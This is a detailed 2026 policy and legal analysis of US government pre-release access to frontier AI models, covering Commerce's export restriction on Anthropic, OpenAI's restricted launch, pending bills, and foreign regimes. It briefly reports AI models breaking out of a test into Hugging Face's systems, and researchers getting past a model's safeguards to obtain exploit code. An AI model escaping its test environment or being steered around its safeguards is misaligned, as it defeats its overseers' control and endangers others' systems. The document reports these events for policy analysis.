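A developer can legally refuse to show the government a covered frontier model before release, because Executive Order 14409 leaves that choice to the company. But the government has other powers over AI developers, and it used one against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. Two weeks after that, OpenAI restricted the launch of a new model at officials' request.

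### What section 3(c) rules out

Under section 3(c), as published in the Federal Register, nothing "in this section" may be read as authorising a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This is a rule for interpreting section 3, so an agency that began demanding permits for new models couldn't cite that section as its authority.

Section 3(c) of the order doesn't stop agencies from using powers granted elsewhere. Section 5(a) preserves whatever authority Congress has given them through laws on exports, defence production and government purchasing. The government also gives up very little through section 3(c), because an executive order couldn't have created a licensing system on its own.

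Trump could also have told agencies not to use their other powers against a developer merely because it declined to take part. But the developer couldn't have enforced that instruction in court, and Trump could have withdrawn it at any time.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) says the order stops short of formal licensing, which accurately describes the text. CRS also warns that a voluntary arrangement could have gaps if major developers decline to participate. That risk gives officials a reason to press them to take part.

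### The export restriction on Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anyone who bypassed all of Fable's safeguards would therefore have had a model close to Mythos.

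Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for particular exports. They bind the company that receives them, and the department doesn't have to publish a general rule first. According to Just Security, Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

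Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model anywhere in the world, including inside the United States, where the rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under the export regulations, "foreign" excludes lawful permanent residents but includes companies incorporated abroad. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

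The directive did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. A company that could verify nationality might have kept its American customers, so the same kind of letter could have a much smaller effect on another developer.

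Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern. The company later identified the trigger as a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

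Anthropic argued that this was a minor failure. In its own tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but officials have offered little technical detail to counter it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

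Commerce lifted the restriction in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
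| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic switches off both models |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5, and OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 generally |

Accounts differ on whether the episode lasted 18 or 19 days. The legal controls were in place for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, but the public could not use Fable until a day later.

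Lutnick's formal explanation for the withdrawal cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is when a controlled item reaches someone who shouldn't have it, such as a foreign military. He also explained the withdrawal on X, writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). Alignment with US interests is a much looser standard, and another developer would have trouble knowing whether its model met it.

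Anthropic made concessions. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after the company agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks.

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the "Covered Models". The phrase probably refers to the two models in the dispute. It is not good evidence that the NSA's director had designated them under the order, because the agencies still had until 1 August to set the threshold.

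On the day the controls ended, Anthropic pledged to give government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to assign technical staff to help the evaluators and to set aside significant computing power for government research. Anthropic described the pledges as a mix of existing work and new proposals. They go further than section 3(b), which only invites developers to provide access, and the company announced them right after 18 days in which it couldn't sell its best model.

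The government restricted Fable three days after its release, but not to punish Anthropic for refusing to cooperate beforehand. Anthropic says that US officials took part in red-teaming the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. This may worry other developers more than a punishment for refusing would, since early cooperation did not prevent the restriction.

### OpenAI's limited preview

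OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) said that the company was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies received access and that the government had approved them. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) likewise wrote that customers needed government clearance. OpenAI's announcement did not say that the government had approved the companies or had to clear them.

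The request followed concerns in the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, which cites a report by The Information.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI described a request rather than a legal order, so it could presumably have declined. It said that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. It still agreed because it thought a short restriction was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This implies that refusing might have led to a longer delay, although OpenAI did not say what it thought the government would do.

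In the same announcement, OpenAI attributed the phased release partly to its own uncertainty about risks that benchmarks can't capture. But in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open one. The government's request therefore seems to have changed the launch, even if OpenAI had some reason to be careful anyway.

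OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models, did not reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk in the company's safety policy. In tests on the code of the Chromium and Firefox web browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working exploit on its own. Officials may have had classified results that looked worse, or they may have wanted more time.

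The preview lasted 13 days. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress treats this passage as confirmation that the government now approves releases, but the phrase could also mean that officials had finished their tests and had no further objections. Approval and a lack of objections are much the same for a company that has agreed to wait until the government is satisfied.

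### Does this amount to licensing?

In an ordinary licensing system, the law forbids an activity without a permit, sets a standard for granting permits and penalises anyone who goes ahead without one. "De facto licensing" means developers need government consent in practice, although no law requires it.

Adam Conner, a vice president at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that such a system now exists. He concedes that no single step created it, but he argues that the administration sets the standard models must meet, influences who receives them early and has affected when companies release them. The export restriction is the penalty in his account. On this view, OpenAI didn't need its own letter on 26 June because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

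Americans for Responsible Innovation, which led the September letter calling for publication of the framework, reached the same conclusion in *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, which also uses the phrase "de facto" licensing. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the framework was truly voluntary among the questions still open.

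The framework's design can also create pressure without any threat. *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, points out that a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government, because the benchmark is classified. The government's role in choosing trusted partners also makes participation commercially valuable. But a company that responds to these incentives is in a different position from one that fears a shutdown, and businesses often seek voluntary certifications for similar reasons.

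The strongest evidence of a threat comes from Kessler's testimony. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler pointed to the "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose developers don't follow the order's pathway, and said that companies were now aware of them. The condition about the pathway is the reporter's paraphrase, so Kessler may have put it more loosely. Still, he was responsible for export controls and was answering a question about companies that might not volunteer.

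The administration's simplest reply is that section 3(c) disclaims licensing. This describes the law correctly, but Conner's argument is about practice, and the clause doesn't cover the powers Kessler discussed. In July, a White House official claimed that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, unless "decide" includes agreeing to a request the company would rather have refused.

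Developers had reasons to cooperate long before June. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, when nobody was threatening them with export controls. They sell to government agencies, they can learn from testers with classified knowledge, and refusing an inspection would leave them in a much worse position after a disaster. The Council on Foreign Relations, as quoted by hightechir, expects the leading American developers to take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". A company that takes part for this reason is responding to possible government action, but not to a threat against a particular model.

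The security risk was real too. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A government that learned of a possible way around Fable's safeguards had reason to worry that foreign intelligence services would also find it. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. He objects mainly to one president holding this power without rules, disclosure or court review. An administration could, for example, secretly make one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's.

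Anthropic, too, says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Congress define each agency's role by statute and give CAISI the lead in evaluating models.

Neither June case was licensing on its own. Commerce's action against Anthropic was compulsory but came after the model's release. OpenAI received its request before general release, but nobody has produced a legal order behind it. Conner's argument depends on OpenAI having complied because of the power used against Anthropic. This is plausible, especially since the cases were two weeks apart, but OpenAI has not said that this was its reason.

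The Anthropic case proves that the government can force a frontier model off the market within hours by private letter, at least until a court intervenes. In the OpenAI case, an informal request was enough to restrict a major launch. Neither case shows what happens to a company that stays out of the framework, because both companies were cooperating and the agencies had not yet finished writing the framework. The clearest test would be whether officials sent a letter to a developer that declined to take part and then released a model they thought dangerous.

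Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, before there was any order, so a developer that later released a new model to a few customers first may have been acting on its own judgement. A limited launch is evidence of licensing only if there is some sign that officials asked for it and that the company would otherwise have launched differently. Altman's post provides that sign for GPT-5.6.

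Participation is therefore legally voluntary under the order, but that is a poor guide to what a developer should expect if officials think its model is dangerous.

### Is using a model an export?

Export control law is the power the government has actually used on a frontier model, and the legal basis for that use is open to serious doubt. Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

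The main difficulty is that a customer abroad who uses Fable doesn't receive the model. The customer sends a prompt to a server, where the model runs, and gets back an answer. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as not an export, and the industry has relied on those opinions since. Mayer Brown adds that a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't have that authority now. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes write a bill just to settle a doubt.

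To cover foreigners inside the United States, Commerce has to rely on the concept of a "deemed export". Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the release reveals the technology. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access is not enough, and the regulations don't treat sharing object code (the machine-readable form of a program) as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

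Commerce could answer that access eventually gives away the technology, because distillation lets a foreign laboratory copy much of a model's ability from its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that object code can also be reverse-engineered, yet the regulations don't count sharing it as a release. The distillation argument would also be more convincing for a rival developer sending millions of prompts than for an accountant in Toronto. The directive is easier to justify for any foreign employees of Anthropic who handle the model's weights, because the weights are the technology.

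The directive was also much broader than the risk it cited. Mayer Brown thinks public information supports a concern about foreign military intelligence, given what the models can reportedly do. But it finds no precedent for turning that concern into a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

### Procedure and free speech

On 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions about the directive in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem voluntarily, and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

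Kessler said in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to, because is-informed letters work differently from licence applications. This doesn't fully answer the House members, who had asked about identifying an emerging technology, not granting a licence.

Procedural objections may have more force in Congress than in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to give public notice and lets people challenge arbitrary decisions. To win in court, a company would probably have to show that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act or violated the Constitution.

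The constitutional argument would rest largely on free speech. Courts are suspicious of any rule that makes people get permission before they publish. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Courts have not settled how far that protection extends to a model's weights or answers. Judges might well accept a licensing law with clear standards and quick review, even if they rejected a private letter that lacked both.

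Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, is an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argues that the government exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which gave the government a good argument that the court had nothing left to undo. The most important legal questions about the June directive may therefore go unanswered until Commerce sends another letter.

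### The Defense Production Act and government contracts

The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting rule, might support a demand for access. It lets the president require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work and to supply information about their industry. An agency could perhaps use it to order time with a model, although a developer might object that it does not yet sell an unreleased model. The Act is less suited to stopping a company from releasing a model to other customers. Congress must also periodically renew many of the Act's powers.

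The government can also use its position as a customer to pressure a developer. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unreliable or hostile suppliers out of government systems. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label publicly under the statutes involved, and its executives said it could cost the company billions of dollars, according to the Reuters report *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (Newsmax, 2026).

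That dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about access before release. The Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The designation came three months before the executive order, so it can't be a penalty for anything under the framework. But it shows how much a disagreement with the government can hurt a developer, because the designation stopped defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology in their Pentagon work.

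The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled against the government in August. She found that the government's actions reflected "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The government maintains that it acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, not because of the company's views.

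Anthropic lost its challenge to the other designation on 25 September, when a panel of the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld it by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier's restrictions on its own product can be a supply-chain risk even if the supplier has no hostile intent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions as that kind of risk.

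If the majority's reading stands, the Pentagon could use the same statute against other American developers whose terms interfere with its operations. The statute wouldn't clearly cover a company that supplied its released models without restrictions but declined to show the NSA an unreleased one. It would also pose little risk to a developer with no direct or indirect federal customers, but the largest developers have such customers.

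On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the panel's ruling, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign suppliers into one that could apply to every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

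## What would a binding duty to give access contain?

A law requiring developers to give a government access to unreleased models would have to settle at least eight points. Executive Order 14409 leaves most of them undecided or open to negotiation, which is easier in a voluntary arrangement than in a law with penalties.

| Part of the duty | What a legislature has to decide | What the order provides |
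|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Every developer, or only large ones | Nobody |
| Trigger | Compute, capability, revenue or an official's decision | A classified cyber threshold |
| What the developer hands over | Test results, use of the model, or its weights | "Access", undefined |
| Deadline | When access starts and how long officials have | Up to 30 days before trusted partners |
| Standstill | Whether release must wait for officials to finish | None |
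| Penalties | Fines, prison or loss of the market | None |
| Confidentiality | Who may see the material and how they may use it | "Appropriate" protections |
| Court review | Which decisions a developer can challenge, and how soon | None based on the order |

The standstill, the period a developer must wait before release, would probably affect its plans most. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it, though officials can extend the wait by asking for more documents. Once the wait ends, the companies can proceed unless officials block the merger, which generally requires going to court.

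### The European Union

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the AI Act's test for systemic risk, or after learning that it will. The notice can therefore arrive well before launch. The notice must include evidence that the model meets the test, but the developer doesn't have to hand over the model.

The Commission gained much stronger powers on 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand documents and other information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power if the documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access through an application programming interface (API), the connection that lets other software use a model, or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission must give its reasons and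 set a deadline. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code.

These powers mainly concern models already on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and developers don't need the Commission's approval to launch. The Commission might try to demand information about an unreleased model that a developer has told it about, but the definition would give the developer a good argument against letting officials test it.

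The Commission's agreement with Anthropic on Mythos dates from June 2026, before these powers began, so it must have depended on Anthropic's consent. A developer's consent may not be enough when a third party controls exports. The American controls on Mythos 5 that month covered foreign nationals everywhere, so while they lasted they would have applied to European officials too.

### China's filing before launch

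China has the clearest checkpoint before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general chatbots, and companies complete the process before release. Regulators can also inspect a service, require its provider to explain its training data and algorithms, and order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service. They must keep any trade secrets they learn during inspections confidential.

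China's rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever the model's size, so a modest chatbot can need a filing while a much more powerful model used only inside a company does not. The rules largely concern content, including material that the government regards as a threat to state power or social stability. They show that a government can make companies wait before launch, but they are a poor guide to testing for hacking ability.

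### Britain's access and the American request

Britain has no law that compels developers to give UK AISI access to their models, so the institute relies on their cooperation. In September 2026, the United States showed how easily another government can interrupt that cooperation.

That month the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until American authorities had judged them secure, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The report describes a policy requiring White House approval before Britain could evaluate a model. *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, instead calls it a request. Neither report identifies a legal order, so "request" may be more accurate, although a developer that remembered June's export controls might not have felt free to refuse.

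The administration reversed its position in October. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the next day that UK AISI would keep its access to models before release. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

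A British statute would only partly help. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but an American developer facing conflicting orders from the two governments might delay its British launch. The dispute also harmed American testing, because UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget and can find problems that the American centre would miss.

### Five proposals in Congress

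Five American proposals deal with testing AI systems or stopping dangerous ones. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (H.R. 6356) in December 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June 2026. On 23 July they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which turns one part of that draft into a bill. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) the same day.

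| Proposal | What it covers | Main duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Models above 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or designed for certain dangerous fields, if people in the US can use them | Test the model and notify a federal office before deployment | Expired with the last Congress |
| H.R. 6356 | Algorithms used in important decisions about people | Evaluate the algorithm for harm before deployment | In House committees |
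| Great American AI Act | Models above 10^26 operations, from developers with over $50 million in yearly revenue | Transparency and outside audits | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for big spenders | Reports, audits and obedience to emergency orders | In House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems developed with over $100 million of compute, from companies earning at least $500 million from them | Keep the ability to shut the system down | In a House committee |

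S. 5616, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act do not expressly require a developer to let federal officials run a model before release.

S. 5616 comes closest to a binding duty to give access. It used the term "covered frontier artificial intelligence model" but, unlike the 2026 order, used compute to determine which models were covered. A new office in the Commerce Department would have designed an evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and the developer would have run it and submitted the results. Officials could then have asked for any "additional materials" they considered necessary, which might have included use of the model.

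The office would have had 90 days to finish a review and could have prohibited deployment if the developer had not sufficiently reduced the risks. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model would have carried up to ten years in prison, and failing to comply with the Act would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill would also have required officials to set up procedures to protect proprietary information.

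But the bill did not expressly require developers to wait while officials reviewed a model. It barred them from deploying a model that officials had prohibited. On a literal reading, a developer could have released a model the day after submitting its results. The Secretary of Commerce could have closed this gap with regulations on timing, which the bill allowed but did not require.

A developer that did wait could have waited 280 days if officials had used all the time allowed for the first review, a second review and an appeal to the Secretary, including five days after each review to announce the result. The wait could have been even longer, because the first 90-day period would have started only when officials accepted the developer's notice, and the bill set no deadline for accepting it. The bill also provided no special route to court, so a developer would have had to rely on general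 administrative law.

**The Great American AI Act** would write CAISI and its duties into law. The centre would evaluate AI systems, but its work on security practices would use public or "voluntarily provided" information and audit reports. The 269-page draft also covers the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Mollenkamp, writing for CQ Roll Call, singles out its three-year bar on state laws about AI development as a source of pushback. The White House was sceptical because it disliked strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

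**The FRONTIER Act** would require outside inspection instead of government access. Every developer above the compute threshold would have to publish a report by the time it deployed a new model. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would count as "very large" and would also need inspection by an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

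The auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework, while the verification organisation would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The verification organisation would also cover models used only inside the company. It could see unredacted records and use the company's systems, and would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. Officials could order extra assessments and see the supporting material, so they would learn a good deal about an unreleased model without running it themselves.

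The bill deals sensibly with partner previews. A developer that gives a model to partners under confidentiality terms for security reasons could delay its public report until the wider release if it sent the report to the Commerce Department by the time the partners got the model.

The bill also gives the Secretary of Commerce power to suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does certain things, such as helping with a cyber weapon. A provisional order could last 45 days. Officials would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip both in an emergency. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could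 renew it by making a new finding each time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until there was a final one. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March and the developer asked for a hearing the next day, the Secretary would have until 1 April to decide. The provisional order would lapse a week after that decision unless a final order replaced it. June's controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so an order of the same length could have ended before a non-constitutional challenge was possible.

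In return, the government would have to give developers written reasons and notify Congress within three days. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have stopped the June letter, because the Commerce Department justified the letter by the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a future administration could try the same argument.

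**The AI Kill Switch Act** deals with what happens after something goes wrong. Large AI companies would have to be able to stop a system or cut off its users, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, but only after determining that an incident has already occurred. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes this power more broadly, as covering systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm.

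A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the request would be refused automatically if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, so an order could reach judges sooner under this bill than under the FRONTIER Act. Ignoring an order could cost a company $20 million a day. The information companies submitted would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws.

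**H.R. 6356**, a civil rights bill, appears in this debate because the Congressional Research Service cites it as legislation that would mandate evaluation before deployment. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, it applies to algorithms used in decisions about matters such as jobs, education and housing. It could therefore cover a small program that ranks job applicants, but might not cover a model that is excellent at hacking. Under the Senate version, as summarised by Congress Docket, a company would first consider whether harm was plausible and, if so, hire an independent auditor for a full evaluation.

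### What the elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a majority of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed expires when the new one begins on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but the committee process starts again.

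According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. As introduced, the bill would stop states from setting their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. Her new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also widen incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. The change of majority should help Trahan more than most because she sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has jurisdiction.

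These majorities are too small to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need the votes of up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even before a veto, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. Trump has repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, although Reuters suggested in October that his position might be shifting.

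A binding access law in 2027 would therefore need either substantial Republican support or the president's signature. There is some reason to expect such Republican support. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans among the bill's six original sponsors, and members of both parties have started an AI safety caucus in the House. The new majority could also use subpoenas and hearings, which don't require the president's agreement, to ask for the unpublished framework.

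States may act first. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. Stricter laws in those states would give developers more reason to want a single federal rule, and Trahan's opponents more reason to resist a version that leaves the state laws in place.

### Audits and incident reports instead of access

The administration's own alternative is self-policing. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of control, described in Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous behaviour, including unauthorised hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it independently, and a board committee reviews the audits and makes sure the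 company fixes any problems.

CNA reported that the White House met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 3 December and announced dates for putting this into practice. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" for their board committees to have met to review compliance.

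This is a fast schedule for an audit. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have a month before the board committee met, while the company might still be writing the standards it was supposed to follow. The first review can probably confirm that the teams and procedures exist, but not that they work.

The Accord also leaves much to each company, which hires its own auditor. The auditor examines the company's controls rather than testing how well the model can hack. There is no formal enforcement, and Trump called the commitments "morally binding". They might still have some indirect legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. It is already investigating several AI developers for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertised its compliance with the Accord while ignoring it would risk FTC action.

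Incident reporting is the other alternative. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers "must" report security incidents involving their models, according to a single sentence in The Business Times that gives no deadline, definition, penalty or legal basis. A task force can't ordinarily create a duty for private companies by announcing one, and this group first met only in late October, according to Baker Botts. In November the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, was still calling for mandatory incident reporting, which suggests it did not think the announcement had created such a duty.

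Whether a bill would cover July's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models depends on how it defines an incident. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it had lost control of a model. It makes no exception for tests, so it would probably cover the break-in. The AI Kill Switch Act counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the episode began in a structured test. The government could answer that the test ended when the models reached someone else's computers, but a better definition would avoid the argument.

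The main reason to want access as well as audits and incident reports is that officials can learn what a new model can do before attackers have it. An incident report can reveal harm during development, and an audit can find that a company ignored its own rules, but neither provides this information unless the auditor tests the model and passes on the results in time.

### Would compulsion be worth the cost?

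The basic argument for a binding duty is that careless developers, whose models most need review, are probably more likely than careful ones to decline a voluntary review. A voluntary system can also put cooperative developers at a disadvantage, since a company that waits 30 days may lose customers to one that doesn't. A common rule would remove that disadvantage among developers selling in the United States, but not relative to a foreign rival selling elsewhere.

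A statute can also protect developers by requiring written reasons, setting a time limit and sending disputes to a judge. The order does none of these. After the events of June, some companies might prefer a clear duty to an informal request backed by uncertain powers.

The most obvious drawback is delay. Suppose a company expects a new model to add 10% to its $20 billion in yearly revenue. Waiting 30 days would postpone roughly $164 million in sales. Delay would also keep new models from cyber defenders, an objection OpenAI raised in June.

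A penalty also has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from early release. On these figures, a company that skipped the 30 days would risk at most $30 million at S. 5616's rate of $1 million a day, much less than it stood to gain. Over the same period, the FRONTIER Act's maximum for breaking an emergency order would be $300 million, and the AI Kill Switch Act's would be $600 million. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would also be $600 million. Companies could treat a low daily fine as a fee for early release, which may be why S. 5616 also includes prison.

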